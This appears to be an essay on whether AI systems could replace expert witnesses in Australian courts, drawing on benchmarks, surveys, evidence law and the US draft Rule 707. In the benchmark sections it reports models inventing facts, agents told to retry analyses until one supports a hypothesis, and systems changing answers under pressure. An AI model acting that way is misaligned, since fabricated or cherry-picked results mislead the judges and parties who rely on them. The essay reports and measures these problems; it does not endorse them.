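The main evidence is a British survey published on 7 November 2025 by Bond Solon, which trains expert witnesses. According to *AI*, an article for experts by the law firm Kennedys, 20% of respondents had used AI in their work as expert witnesses, up from 9.31% the year before. Most of them had used it for research, and others to rephrase text, check grammar or calculate results from data.

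The earlier sample must have included at least 204 people, because no smaller number of respondents gives a figure that rounds to 9.31%. If the 2025 sample was at least as large, the increase is too big to be due to chance. The respondents may still not represent experts in general, and some may have been unwilling to admit using AI. The survey is also more than a year old, and AI has improved a lot since, so the true share is probably higher now.

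Nearly nine in ten respondents wanted specific guidance. The Academy of Experts, a British professional body, published such guidance in January 2026, according to Kennedys' *AI and the expectations for expert witnesses*.

Another survey result is more relevant to Lee's worry about partisanship. One expert said a solicitor had insisted on supplying an AI-written draft report. The Law Society Gazette reports that 14% of experts said they would accept work on those terms, and that Mr Justice Waksman called the solicitor's conduct "a gross breach of duty". With AI, a solicitor who knows no engineering can produce a plausible engineer's report in an afternoon and then look for an engineer to sign it. Disclosure rules would expose this only if the engineer, whom the solicitor is paying, disclosed where the draft came from.

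### What disclosure leaves unchecked

A truthful disclosure can still leave out the most important fact. In the invented share-price dispute, suppose the shareholders' economist asks an AI system to run the event study with every combination of two benchmarks, five periods for estimating normal returns and three event windows. The 30 versions might take a few minutes. She picks one with a statistically significant result. Her report opens with a concise, true statement that she used generative AI to analyse the price data in part four, but the statement omits the other 29 versions.

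If the announcement had no effect and the 30 tests were independent, the chance that at least one would come out significant is:

1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 79%

The tests would share most of their data, so the real chance is lower, but still above the 5% that a reader of her report would assume. Economists have always been able to try several versions and report the best, but AI makes this faster and cheaper, and so more tempting.

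A court could deal with this by ordering each economist to hand over the data, the code and a list of every version they ran. The company's economist could then use AI to run all 30 versions and show whether the chosen one was typical. AI makes it cheaper to check an expert's work as well as to help produce it, and the party with less money may gain the most. But the order would have to require more than the Federal Court's standard disclosure. The New South Wales record of prompts is closer to what is needed, though it might omit versions that the economist ran herself with code the AI had written.

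Such checks work less well when the expert's contribution is choosing which research to cite. If AI found 12 papers on excavation damage and missed the three with contrary findings, the engineer could verify every citation, sign the tribunal's certificate honestly and still mislead the court. The opposing engineer might know of the missing papers. That is a reason to keep opposing experts, but doing so would preserve much of the expense that Lee wants to reduce.

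### Cheaper reports or longer ones

AI could reduce that expense by making each report cheaper. In the invented example, the two engineers' written reports and replies accounted for $60,000 of the $80,000 total. Suppose AI cuts the cost of each page by 40%, even after counting the time the engineers spend checking its work.

| | Written reports | Everything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | $60,000 | $20,000 | $80,000 |
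| With AI, same length | $36,000 | $20,000 | $56,000 |
| With AI, twice the length | $72,000 | $20,000 | $92,000 |

The saving disappears once the reports are about two-thirds longer. Even a smaller increase would give the lawyers, the other expert and the judge more to read, and the table doesn't include their time.

No study appears to have measured whether expert reports are getting longer or shorter. Elsewhere in the legal system, easier drafting has produced more documents. Clayton Utz's *Learned Friend or just a Large Language Model* notes that Australia's workplace tribunal, the Fair Work Commission, issued its guidance on AI after a reported increase in AI-assisted applications. Kyrou cites a New South Wales appeal in which a self-represented litigant's use of AI added to everyone's costs. Unlike those litigants, an expert's client pays by the hour and may object to a longer bill.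 But AI also makes it easy to answer every point, which will tempt lawyers who are afraid to leave one unanswered.

Page limits would help if courts enforced them, though Taset overran its limit in the referee case without any help from AI.

Costs would fall further if experts checked the AI's work less, but their checking is the main reason to trust the report. An expert's signature is worth paying for only if the expert can tell when the AI is wrong. In her November speech, Smith warned against "the outsourcing of your opinions to an AI agent", and an expert under pressure to charge less could gradually start doing this without breaking any disclosure rule.

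## How well AI systems do the work of an expert

How much an expert has to check depends on how often the AI is wrong, which varies greatly between parts of the job. The engineer in the cracked-building case does calculations, reads research, chooses a method, inspects the walls and tells the court how sure she is. Most evidence on how well AI does these tasks comes from tests designed for other purposes. The best systems of late 2026 calculate about as well as leading specialists, but they are much less dependable at reading long documents, interpreting pictures and flagging questions they can't answer.

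### Calculating

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems from specialists in theoretical physics. A world expert could solve a typical problem in about a day or less, but an expert in a neighbouring field would need considerably longer. Many contributors changed part of a calculation from one of their recent papers, so a solver had to find, reconstruct and adapt the original method. The answers were numbers that were hard to guess or look up. Five AI agents, each a model with tools for writing and running code, attempted the problems without human hints.

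With access to the web, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 of the 50 problems right, at an average cost of about US$2.33 each. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 got 46 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash got 34. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM 5.3, which anyone can download, got 27 and 21. Because the models differ this much, an expert who discloses only that she used AI for a calculation tells the court very little about how far to trust the result.

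The researchers at first marked several more of Astra's answers wrong. When the specialists rechecked, they found subtle errors in their own solutions, and Astra's answer was right each time. An expert whose AI system gets a different figure should probably recheck her own work before dismissing the system's answer.

The problem that Astra missed, which no other model solved either, gave a curve and asked for an equation that would produce it. Much expert evidence also requires reasoning from a result back to its cause, as when an engineer works out what caused cracks. This is only a hint that AI may be weaker at such reasoning, because it was a single problem and its solution relied on a rather loose reading of the question.

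Each agent attempted each problem only once. If the 50 problems were a random sample of such calculations, Astra's score would be consistent with a true success rate from about 89% to nearly 100%. *PHYRD* (2026), a set of 106 problems about deriving results in theoretical physics, warns that a correct number does not by itself establish that the argument behind it is valid. This matters in court too, because *Dasreef* requires an expert to show how her knowledge leads to her opinion.

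An event study is far easier than these problems, and opposing economists rarely disagree because one of them can't add up.

### Finding and reading research

The physics test also shows that the models have learned a lot of specialist literature. Without web access, Astra and Opus each solved 46 problems, many of which depend on formulas from research papers. But Astra wrongly rejected two problems as impossible when it couldn't search.

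Some mistakes came from misusing a good source. Opus took its starting data from a relevant paper, although the question specified different data. Gemini and GLM took formulas from a paper about five-dimensional spacetime and applied them unchanged to a four-dimensional problem. A synthesis for a court could make the same kind of mistake by applying a formula for clay to a building on sand, and its link would still lead to a real paper that contained the formula.

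AI models still have difficulty with long professional documents. Surge AI's GDP.pdf test measures how well models reason over such documents and meet detailed criteria. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) reports a score of 33.4% for Google's new model, Neon, in line with the best results so far. With a setting that allows more reasoning, Neon scored only 28.0%. These percentages depend on how demanding the criteria are, so they do not mean that two-thirds of what Neon wrote was false. They are still a good reason not to rely on an AI system's summary of a long file.

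Omissions are harder to spot than errors, and newer models can make more of them. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Sol scored 14 points lower than its predecessor on questions about software because it was more likely to leave out key facts. A court that approved a system for producing syntheses would have to retest it after every update.

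Scientists summarise research carefully in systematic reviews, for which they search for every study on a question by a stated method and explain which ones they excluded. Before relying on AI to do this, a court would want to know what share of the relevant studies the system finds. The physics test and GDP.pdf don't measure that, because the physics test grades only the final answer and GDP.pdf supplies the documents.

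Even a high share may not be enough. Suppose there are 20 studies of excavation damage, five of which contradict the usual view, and the system has a 90% chance of finding each. It will find 18 on average, which sounds thorough. But the chance that it misses at least one of the five contrary studies is:

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%

The risk is greater if the contrary studies appeared in obscure journals.

### Choosing a method

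AI systems differ over methods much as people do. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, had AI agents carry out 4,946 complete statistical analyses. Each agent received a dataset, a hypothesis to test and a quantity to estimate. It then chose how to clean the data, which other factors to allow for and which statistical model to use.

The first dataset concerned whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin, and the second whether AI assistance makes programmers slower. The third came from American election surveys and concerned whether people who watch more television news have policy views that fit their political label more closely.

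Agents with the same data and the same hypothesis often reached opposite conclusions. In the television analyses, the estimated effect ranged from negative to positive, even among runs that passed an audit. Bertran and colleagues traced the disagreement to choices such as how many other factors to include and whether to pool surveys from different years. A careful analyst can make these choices either way, like the choice between a whole-market and a sector index.

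*Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026), which tested six models on a single task, also found that two AI agents could reach different conclusions from the same data. It concluded that people who use AI to analyse data need to run the task many times. One AI-generated event study would therefore be about as weak a basis for a judgment as one economist's.

*Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026) compared AI analyses of the same red-card data with 29 earlier reports by human teams, and found that 76% of the human reports and 86% of the AI ones answered yes. The human conclusions were spread fairly evenly from weak to strong, while the AI conclusions clustered around a moderate yes and a weak no. A judge who saw only the AI conclusions would get a misleading picture of how specialists disagree.

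The agents in *Many AI Analysts* ran on models from 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, and current models would probably make fewer outright mistakes. But much of the disagreement was between analyses with no obvious mistakes. Better models would still have to choose how to analyse the data, and there is no clear reason to expect them all to make the same choices.

### Examining a building or a patient

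Some expert work starts with looking at something. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in groups of four close variants, to show whether a model that answered one correctly would also get the others right.

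The five best models got 96 to 98% right on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text. This is discouraging for an engineer who hopes to have AI count the cracks in 300 photographs of a wall.

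The test probably exaggerates how often AI fails at easy tasks, because Kelly and colleagues built it from questions that at least one of five older models had already got wrong. But even low error rates add up over a long report. If an analysis has 20 simple steps, and the system gets each one right 97% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that the whole analysis is right is:

0.97²⁰ ≈ 54%

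A person can easily see that a mug is steaming or that a wall has seven cracks, not six. An expert who checked every step would catch most such errors, though she would lose some of the time AI had saved her.

Somebody also has to take the photographs and decide what to photograph, such as the back of a cupboard. A doctor may need to feel a joint or notice that a patient winces. Leading language models can already do most of the basic tasks in an early robotics test by Artificial Analysis, but those tasks are much simpler than a site inspection. For now, AI is much closer to replacing an economist who works from price data than a doctor or engineer who has to physically examine something.

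### Saying "I don't know"

An expert should tell the court when a question is beyond her. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests something similar in AI models, with factual questions about business, law, health, engineering and other fields. A model can answer or decline to answer. The test's "hallucination rate" measures how often the model gives a wrong answer when it should have admitted that it didn't know:

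hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The hallucination rate leaves out the questions a model got right, so a rate of 50% does not mean that half of its answers are wrong. The scores in Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) are enough to work out roughly what happened to every 100 questions. The Opus row is inferred from its hallucination rate and its overall score, which is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong.

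| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial or not attempted | Hallucination rate | Share of full answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4% | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 | 11% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 | 50% | 21% |

(The last row adds up to 99 because of rounding.)

Opus answers the most questions correctly, but about one in five of its full answers is wrong. Argon gives full answers to only half the questions, and those answers are rarely wrong. An engineer who checks everything might prefer Opus because it gives her more correct material to start from, while a judge who can't check the answers would be safer with Argon.

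GPT-6 Astra got 49 of the 50 physics problems right but had a hallucination rate of 50%. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had a rate of 59% in Artificial Analysis' November results. So a model can be excellent at calculation and still make up facts, and a newer version may do so more often. This is a problem for courts, because a lawyer who has seen a system solve hard problems will be inclined to believe it on easy ones.

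Guessing can be reduced, however. TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart* reported a guessing rate of 91% for an earlier Google model on an older set of questions. Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that in November 2025 even the best models gave only slightly more right answers than wrong ones. Carbon's overall score is now 54 on a revised test, from which the firm has removed questions that had become too easy.

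The test measures what models can recall. A system for courts would presumably look facts up, which should reduce the guessing. The test also treats certainty as all or nothing, while an engineer may need to say that the pit probably caused the cracks in the north wall but only possibly those in the south wall. It doesn't measure whether a model's "probably" is right more often than its "possibly", which matters more in a civil trial, where judges decide on the balance of probabilities.

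### From tasks to whole projects

Tests of separate skills can miss how hard it is to combine them. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) gave AI agents real freelance projects and counted how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. In October 2025, the best agent did so on 2.5% of the projects. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that by November 2026 Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%, while Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra were both at about 21%.

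Astra scored 98% on physics calculations and about 21% on whole projects. The tests cover different subjects, so the gap isn't a clean measure of how much harder it is to finish a job than to solve a problem. But an expert report is more like a project than a calculation, because whoever writes one has to work out what the client's question means, notice what is missing from the file, do several kinds of work and make the parts agree.

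The best system still falls short of the professional on nearly three projects in five. But the success rate rose about sixteenfold in 13 months, so the current failure rate is a poor guide to 2036. AI is also improving quickly at engineering. Anthropic reports that its new model designed three working electronic devices from scratch during testing.

### Would AI be less partisan than a hired expert?

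An AI system doesn't hope that the solicitor will hire it again, but it does follow instructions, which the solicitor or the expert may write.

Bertran and colleagues tested how much the instructions matter by giving five groups of agents different versions. They gave the first group neutral wording, told the second that the hypothesis was plausible, and told the third that it was implausible. They told the fourth to look for analyses that supported the hypothesis while staying within conventional practice, and openly encouraged the fifth to keep trying different analyses until one worked.

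The share of analyses that supported the hypothesis was higher with the last set of instructions than among agents that had read that the hypothesis was implausible, by 34 percentage points for the television data and 66 for the programmers. Just calling the hypothesis plausible or implausible made a modest difference.

This is mildly encouraging, because it suggests that a solicitor's casual hint does less harm than an order to find support. In Murrie's experiment, human experts favoured the side they thought had hired them, even though no one had asked them to. The two experiments measured different things, so they can't show that AI is less biased than people. But if the court can see the prompt, it can detect bias that comes from it more easily than an expert's unspoken loyalty. Bertran and colleagues argue that anyone who publishes an AI-generated analysis should disclose the exact prompts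 along with the code and data.

They also had a second AI system audit the full record of each run for invalid methods. It rejected about a third of all runs, including 23% of those by agents with neutral instructions and 57% of those by agents with the strongest encouragement. The audit narrowed the gap between the groups but did not close it.

The analyses that survived are the difficult ones for a court. Like the economist's one version out of 30, each can be defensible at every step and still mislead because somebody chose it for its result. The auditor could see everything the agent had tried, which opponents often cannot. But it ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the four models whose work it was judging, so it may have had some of the same blind spots.

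### One system run by the court, or two run by the parties

If each side uses its own AI system, the result may be much like the present contest between experts, even if neither system is biased. In the invented share-price dispute, once the judge had decided when the company should have spoken, the economists estimated the loss at $3 million and $6 million. Suppose every reasonable analysis of this loss gives a slightly different answer, and the answers follow a bell curve with an average of $4.5 million and a standard deviation of $750,000.

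Each party runs the same neutral system 30 times and shows the court only the result it likes best. If the runs are independent, the highest and lowest of 30 results lie on average about two standard deviations from the middle:

shareholders' choice: $4.5 million + (2.04 × $0.75 million) ≈ $6.0 million

company's choice: $4.5 million − (2.04 × $0.75 million) ≈ $3.0 million

So the parties could recreate the dispute just by choosing which results to show. A system run by the court could instead give the judge all 30 results, about half of which fall between $4 million and $5 million. She could then see that both parties' figures were unusual, though this would not prove that the true loss lies in that range, because all 30 results could share a mistaken assumption.

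The court would still have to decide what counts as a reasonable analysis, and it could not list every option in advance. According to *ForkSCOPE* (2026), when Bertran and colleagues classified the choices their agents had made, about a third of 1,120 items did not fit the categories they had prepared. *ForkSCOPE* also notes that an audit of whole analyses does not isolate which choices are unsound. The parties would want to be heard on those choices.

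A court could also use AI to test a human expert's report. Bertran and colleagues gave their agents the written method of one human team that had studied the red-card data, and allowed them to depart from it where justified. The agents' results clustered around the team's own estimate, so the choices the team had not written down made little difference. If a court ran this test on an economist's report and the results varied widely, the judge would know the report had left out something important. Both sides could see the test and argue about it, and the economist could explain the missing step.

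A serious drawback of using one system for every case is that its errors repeat. Suppose human experts use a wrong method in 20% of cases, each independently, while a shared system has only a 5% chance of having learned the wrong method but would then apply it every time. Over 50 similar cases, the human experts would make about ten errors. The shared system would average 2.5, but the actual number would be either zero or 50.

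The repeated errors would probably be mundane. A system might always use the whole-market index because most textbooks do, or rely on an engineering standard that has been replaced. It might regularly miss research in other languages. Nobody would be surprised to see the same answer in case after case, and lawyers might even take the agreement as a sign of reliability.

Using several companies' models would help less than one might expect. When Chandra and colleagues turned off web access, Gemini, GLM and DeepSeek all made the same mistake of calculating lengths on a problem that required areas. Running one model 30 times is even less like consulting 30 people. In *CogGym* (2026), which compares people and AI on tests of thinking, repeated answers from a model varied markedly less than answers from different people.

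The owner of a shared system can fix an error everywhere at once, which nobody can do with a profession. But judges may have decided dozens of cases by then. The people who lost them would need to learn of the error, and many would be out of time to appeal. Courts that used such a system would need to keep a public list of its known errors and of the cases in which it had been used.

### What changes in a trial

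Nearly all these tests give the AI system its facts and a clear question. Chandra and colleagues point out that in physics, calculation comes late in the research, after somebody has chosen a worthwhile problem and turned it into something that can be calculated. They think those earlier steps still need human experts. In litigation, lawyers do some of this work when they draft the questions and assumptions, and even a perfect answer doesn't help if the question is bad.

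The documents in a trial also come from people with an interest in the outcome, who may have written some of them with a lawsuit in mind. A human engineer may wonder why the builder's diary is so neat. Nobody was trying to mislead the agents in the physics test, so their scores don't show how they would handle a file that one side had selected to give a false impression.

Some newer tests are closer to legal work. Artificial Analysis runs one with 120 private legal tasks. A model gets no credit for a task if it invents a single important fact, even if it meets every other criterion. A judge would treat an expert report with an invented fact in much the same way. Another test uses long, fragmented medical records like those insurance claims handlers have to read. In both tests, however, someone has decided in advance what a good answer contains, whereas a court hears experts because there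 is no agreed answer.

Opposing experts did agree on a few questions, and a court could use these to test an AI system. In *Brambles*, for example, the economists agreed on the abnormal return. A system given the same price data and announcements, but not the judgment, should get close to their figure. It would have a harder time deciding, as Murphy had to, how much of that return to attribute to the profit forecast, because there is no agreed answer to compare its answer with.

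## Whether a court can accept specialist knowledge from an AI system

A judge cannot use an AI synthesis, even an accurate one, without a lawful basis for relying on it. Lee did not work through the Evidence Act in the oration, and Parliament passed that Act in 1995 with human witnesses in mind. No Australian court appears to have decided whether an AI system's account of specialist knowledge is admissible, so any answer is partly guesswork.

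### A "person" with specialised knowledge

Section 79, the exception for experts, applies where a person has specialised knowledge based on that person's training, study or experience. An AI model is trained in a different sense, and the law does not treat it as a person. The nearest Australian authority is probably *Commissioner of Patents v Thaler* (2022), in which five Federal Court judges held that an AI system could not be the inventor named in a patent application, overturning a single judge's decision that it could. That case concerned patents, but the wording of section 79 is even harder to apply to a machine.

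A human expert could adopt the synthesis instead. In the case of the cracked building, an engineer might read it, check it and tell the court that she agrees. Her opinion would have to be based substantially on her own knowledge, so she would need to know enough to notice a mistake. The result would be an ordinary expert report prepared with AI, and the owners would be paying an engineer again. If she only passed the synthesis on, it would be inadmissible under *Dasreef*, because nothing would connect her knowledge to the opinion. A computer scientist could explain how the system works and how often it is wrong, but could not vouch for its conclusions about clay.

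A bolder argument avoids section 79. The hearsay rule covers a person's out-of-court statements, and arguably only people have opinions. If so, a synthesis is neither hearsay nor opinion, and a court can admit it if it is relevant, as it can a thermometer reading. But an AI system's view of the cracks would then face fewer obstacles than an engineer's, which is hard to defend.

Jeffrey Bellin, an American law professor, sees a similar gap in American law. According to Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), no American rule directly stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was guilty. Bellin would extend the definition of hearsay to statements by AI, so that courts could use the existing exceptions to decide which ones to admit. An Australian judge would more likely close the gap by treating an inference as an opinion, even if an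 AI produced it.

### Research that nobody comes to court to defend

A synthesis also consists largely of what other people have written, and a court ordinarily can't accept a statement made out of court as proof that the statement is true. Experts may still rely on the literature of their field, and in the 2025 *Boral* ruling Lee quoted the American evidence scholar John Henry Wigmore to explain why. A professional knows which authorities to trust and has seen enough of the subject to judge whether a published claim is plausible. But a layman who learned something "only by reading a medical or a mathematical book" cannot testify to it, and nearly all of an AI model's engineering knowledge comes from reading.

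Lee also quoted two earlier rulings. The first came from a class action over the COVID-19 outbreak on the cruise ship *Ruby Princess*, in which the expert reports cited many scientific articles. Justice Stewart set no general limit on how the court could use these articles, but restricted the use of one. No expert report referred to it, it had come up only in cross-examination, and none of the many experts was qualified in its field. The court had no other evidence to weigh it against, and the respondents had no chance to test it. Stewart thought this left the court "in an invidious position".

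The second was *McNickle v Huntsman*, a class action Lee decided in 2024 about whether the weedkiller Roundup causes a type of cancer. He proposed to admit only articles in an expert's field that the expert had read and relied on, or that somebody had used in cross-examination. The articles could be used only to help explain the experts' opinions, as was later the case in *Boral*. He needed an order to limit their use because, under the Act, an article admitted to explain an opinion can otherwise also be used to prove that its contents are true.

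Neither ruling helps a synthesis offered without an expert, because there is no opinion for the articles to explain. Every article is then in the same position as the one treated differently in *Ruby Princess*. Links to the sources make the articles easy to find but do not change what the court may do with them. The Act lets a party ask for the author of a statement to be called as a witness, but a synthesis might cite 60 authors on three continents. A synthesis would be easier to admit if the parties also called experts on part of the question, because the judge could then use it to understand their evidence.

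### Machines, common knowledge and consent

The Act has rules for evidence produced by machines. *Reliability and accuracy of computer-produced evidence* describes section 146 as a rebuttable presumption that a device produced the outcome it ordinarily produces when used properly. A party that tenders a photocopy therefore does not have to call a photocopier technician.

It is much harder to say what an AI system ordinarily produces. If the outcome is a list of articles containing certain words, section 146 might help. If it is a correct account of what engineers know, the party would first need evidence that the system usually gets this right. The other side could then raise a doubt by running the system again and getting a different answer. The section is also limited to material that a party tenders, and the synthesis Lee described might come from the court. Section 147, a similar presumption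 for business records, does not help because it excludes documents produced for a court case.

Section 144 looks more promising at first. It removes the need to prove knowledge that is not reasonably open to question and is either common knowledge or verifiable in a document of unquestionable authority. The judge may acquire such knowledge in any way she thinks fit, presumably including by asking an AI system, but she must give the parties whatever chance to comment they need to avoid unfair prejudice.

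This would cover the boiling point of water and perhaps a formula from a standard engineering table, but not a question on which engineers disagree, and parties rarely hire experts for any other kind. In *Aytugrul v The Queen* (2012), the High Court refused to make a general rule about DNA percentages based on published psychological studies that nobody had proved at the trial, and it would very likely have treated a synthesis of them the same way.

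The simplest way to admit an AI system's synthesis is with the parties' consent. Under section 190, a judge may waive the hearsay and opinion rules if the parties agree, and Lee used this power in *Huntsman* to give effect to the parties' agreement about the articles. A similar order could admit a synthesis, but it would not make the synthesis reliable, and the judge could still give it little weight.

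The parties would need to agree early to use the synthesis. Once the judge had found that the walls were sound before the digging, the developer would expect the synthesis to hurt its case and would refuse. Before that finding, neither side would know whom the synthesis would favour, and both would save money by agreeing. Lee ordered the parties in Blue Sky and McDonald's to confer on AI at about the right stage, although those orders concerned documents.

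In a civil case, a judge may also waive these rules without the parties' consent if the matter is not genuinely in dispute, or if applying them would cause unnecessary expense or delay. Lee could argue that paying two experts to summarise the same research is an unnecessary expense. But the judge must consider how important the evidence is, and the developer could reply that the expense is necessary when the evidence concerns the question that decides the case. This power is therefore more useful for background evidence than for evidence on the central dispute.

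Parliament could change the Act. The Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Is legislative reform necessary for safe use of AI in courts* recognises emerging issues in evidence law but does not propose legislation at this stage, partly because the people consulted identified no clear gaps. Most thought it was too early to legislate. They were mainly considering the tools that courts and lawyers already have, and a synthesis that replaces an expert would give them a clearer gap to discuss.

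### A referee who uses AI

A human referee would avoid nearly all of these difficulties. A referee ordinarily need not follow the rules of evidence and reports to the court instead of testifying, so the report does not have to satisfy section 79. An engineer acting as referee could ask an AI system for a synthesis, read the main articles, inspect the building and send the parties a draft. The presumptions about machines and the common-knowledge rule would not matter, and the parties would not need to waive anything.

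The referee would still have to reach her own conclusions. If she forwarded the system's answer under her own name, the losing side could argue strongly that the court should reject the report, because the court had asked her to conduct the inquiry. She would also need to disclose how she had used AI so that the parties could comment properly on the draft.

Lee's comparison between a synthesis and a referee's report is therefore weaker on admissibility than on the judge's power to reject either one. The referee procedure rests on an Act of Parliament and court rules that appear to assume a human referee who can receive directions, take a fee and answer questions. Appointing an AI system as the referee would probably require new legislation. The version of Lee's model that needs the least new law still uses an engineer but does not have her testify.

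### What could replace cross-examination

Admissible evidence can still be unfair. The parties must know what material the judge is considering and have a chance to answer it, which Lee's model allows. Cross-examination goes further by letting a barrister test an expert's assumptions, reasoning, training and loyalties with questions the expert hasn't prepared for.

Assumptions are easier to test with an AI system than with a person, because the court can change one and run the system again. Suppose it runs 40 times on each version of the cracked-building case, with these invented results:

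| What the court changes | Runs that blame the pit |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 36 of 40 |
| The walls cracked a year before the digging | 9 of 40 |
| The instructions say the developer is paying, not the owners | 34 of 40 |

The date of the cracks clearly matters. The difference between 36 and 34 could easily be chance, so the system shows no obvious bias toward the client. The court would need about 700 runs of each version to have a good chance of detecting a real difference of five percentage points. That is feasible with software, but nobody can ask a human engineer the same question 700 times for each client. Experts who haven't noticed their own bias, like Murrie's psychologists, would probably deny it honestly in the witness box, so repeated runs may be a better test for bias than cross-examination.

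Repeated runs are a poorer test of reasoning, because they show which facts change the result but not whether the engineering is sound. The system's own explanation may not describe what led to its answer. Human experts also rationalise, but an engineer who understands the subject can usually work through the consequences of an unexpected question in front of the judge.

Questioning the AI system directly would not solve this. In *Speech by the Master of the Rolls*, Vos (2026) lists concerns that Chief Justice Andrew Bell of New South Wales has raised about AI, including how calmly a system may withdraw or qualify a confident answer when challenged. An engineer's admission that she was wrong is informative partly because she has something to lose by making it. If an AI system changes its answer for any persistent barrister, the judge learns very little from its admission, and the other side's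 barrister could probably get it to change back.

To examine a system's training, the parties would need to know how its developer tested it and on what kinds of problems. The developer might regard some of this as a trade secret, and may also have an interest in the case, for example if shareholders are suing one of its investors. A court could require independent tests on similar questions before the system is used, but someone would have to pay for them.

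With access to the sources, the parties could check the synthesis against each article, and they could use other companies' models to look for research it had missed. If two models disagreed, the judge would know which points to examine, but agreement would be less informative because models can share mistakes. Neither method helps much when the missing fact is about the building itself and was never published. For example, an engineer under cross-examination may recall that the cracks smelled of fresh plaster, which nobody had thought to ask about.

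A professional body can discipline the engineer if she misleads the court, and none of these tests replaces the personal stake this gives her in the answer.

### The American draft rule

American federal courts have come closer to a specific rule. Their Rule 702 lets an expert testify only if the evidence will help the court, rests on sufficient facts, and comes from reliable methods that the expert has reliably applied. The rule also covers an expert's reliance on AI. The problem arises when a party offers an AI's conclusion without an expert. The law firm Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* gives the example of a patient who uses an AI diagnostic report to show that a doctor missed something.

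In May 2025, the federal judiciary's Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules voted 8–1, with the Department of Justice dissenting, to seek public comment on a new Rule 707. The version in the UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707* would have required "machine-generated" evidence to meet the standards of Rule 702 if the same evidence from a human would count as expert evidence. It would have exempted the output of basic scientific instruments.

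Some critics feared that the rule would encourage parties to use AI without an expert. Andrea Roth, a Berkeley law professor whose suggestions influenced the drafting, replied that existing law already allows this, as Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* reports. Most public comments objected that "machine-generated" was too broad.

The committee therefore rewrote the rule. The new draft, which Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, sets out, applies to a "product of artificial intelligence" that a party offers without an expert witness and that would fall under Rule 702 if a witness testified to it. It has four main parts:

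1. The party offering the output must show that it meets the same standards as expert testimony.
2. The party must ordinarily provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the output. In exceptional circumstances, the court may rely on other proof.
3. The party must give the other side reasonable notice.
4. The rule does not apply to facts so well established that a court can accept them without proof.

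Under the accompanying note, courts would ask whether independent evaluators and the other side can get access to the system, whether anyone has tested it in similar circumstances, and whether its output can be reproduced. If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the court should usually find that the method has not been shown to be reliable, though studies showing a low error rate could overcome this. The note acknowledges that the inability to cross-examine AI remains "a concern", and suggests warning the jury that a machine's output can be wrong.

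A synthesis for a judge like Lee would do well on some of these points, because the court would already have settled the facts and there would be no jury to sway. But except in rare cases, the party would still need an expert on the AI system. The owners of the cracked building, for example, might have to hire a computer scientist instead of a structural engineer. If a court used the same system repeatedly, one such witness could perhaps cover many cases, which is an argument for having the court validate the system once and publish the results.

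On 7 May 2026, the committee decided not to publish the new draft for comment until technology experts had examined it. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) calculated that no version could take effect for more than three years. The committee scheduled a symposium for October 2026 on whether the rule is necessary, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration*. No account of the outcome appears to be public. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the wider project on AI rules. Bellin's abstract says the federal proposal did not survive public comment, which is true of the 2025 wording, but the committee had not formally abandoned the rewritten rule when Furman reported.

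### Vos, Lee and consent

The parties' agreement might make a synthesis admissible. Lee disagrees with Sir Geoffrey Vos about whether such an agreement could also let a machine decide the case. Vos, who as Master of the Rolls heads the civil justice system in England and Wales, spoke in Sydney on 18 August 2026, four days before Lee's oration.

Lee's main position was that it is essential to the rule of law to resist autonomous machine-made decisions "without the fully informed consent of the parties". He can imagine consenting parties choosing an answer from a machine in minutes, at little or no cost, over waiting months or years for a judge. He suggested that this might begin with largely formulaic questions, such as personal injury damages or the value of shares in a shareholder dispute.

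Vos pointed out that people already accept some machine-made decisions. eBay handles 60 million disputes a year and reportedly resolves 90% of them without human intervention. In December 2025, the American Arbitration Association announced an AI arbitrator for small construction disputes argued only on documents. A human arbitrator reviews its draft decisions.

Vos also accepts that the parties' agreement would not be enough to put an AI judge in an existing court. He thinks the right to a human decision is so deeply entrenched that only legislation could change it, and he asked whether people should keep a final appeal to a human. He had treated consent as an open question in February 2026, when New Law Journal's *Sir Geoffrey Vos on justice in the machine age* (2026) quoted him as saying that human judges must be central to "final justice decisions affecting people's lives". In *What a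 difference a year makes*, Vos gave as one reason for caution that courts are the last resort, so a wrong decision usually cannot be corrected once the appeals are over.

Lee said he agreed with much of Vos's lecture, but that consent "does not, to my mind, quite reach the heart of the problem". He sees judging as a human, evaluative activity carried out by an arm of government, so he thinks some aspects of it must remain human "whether the parties are content to surrender them or not".

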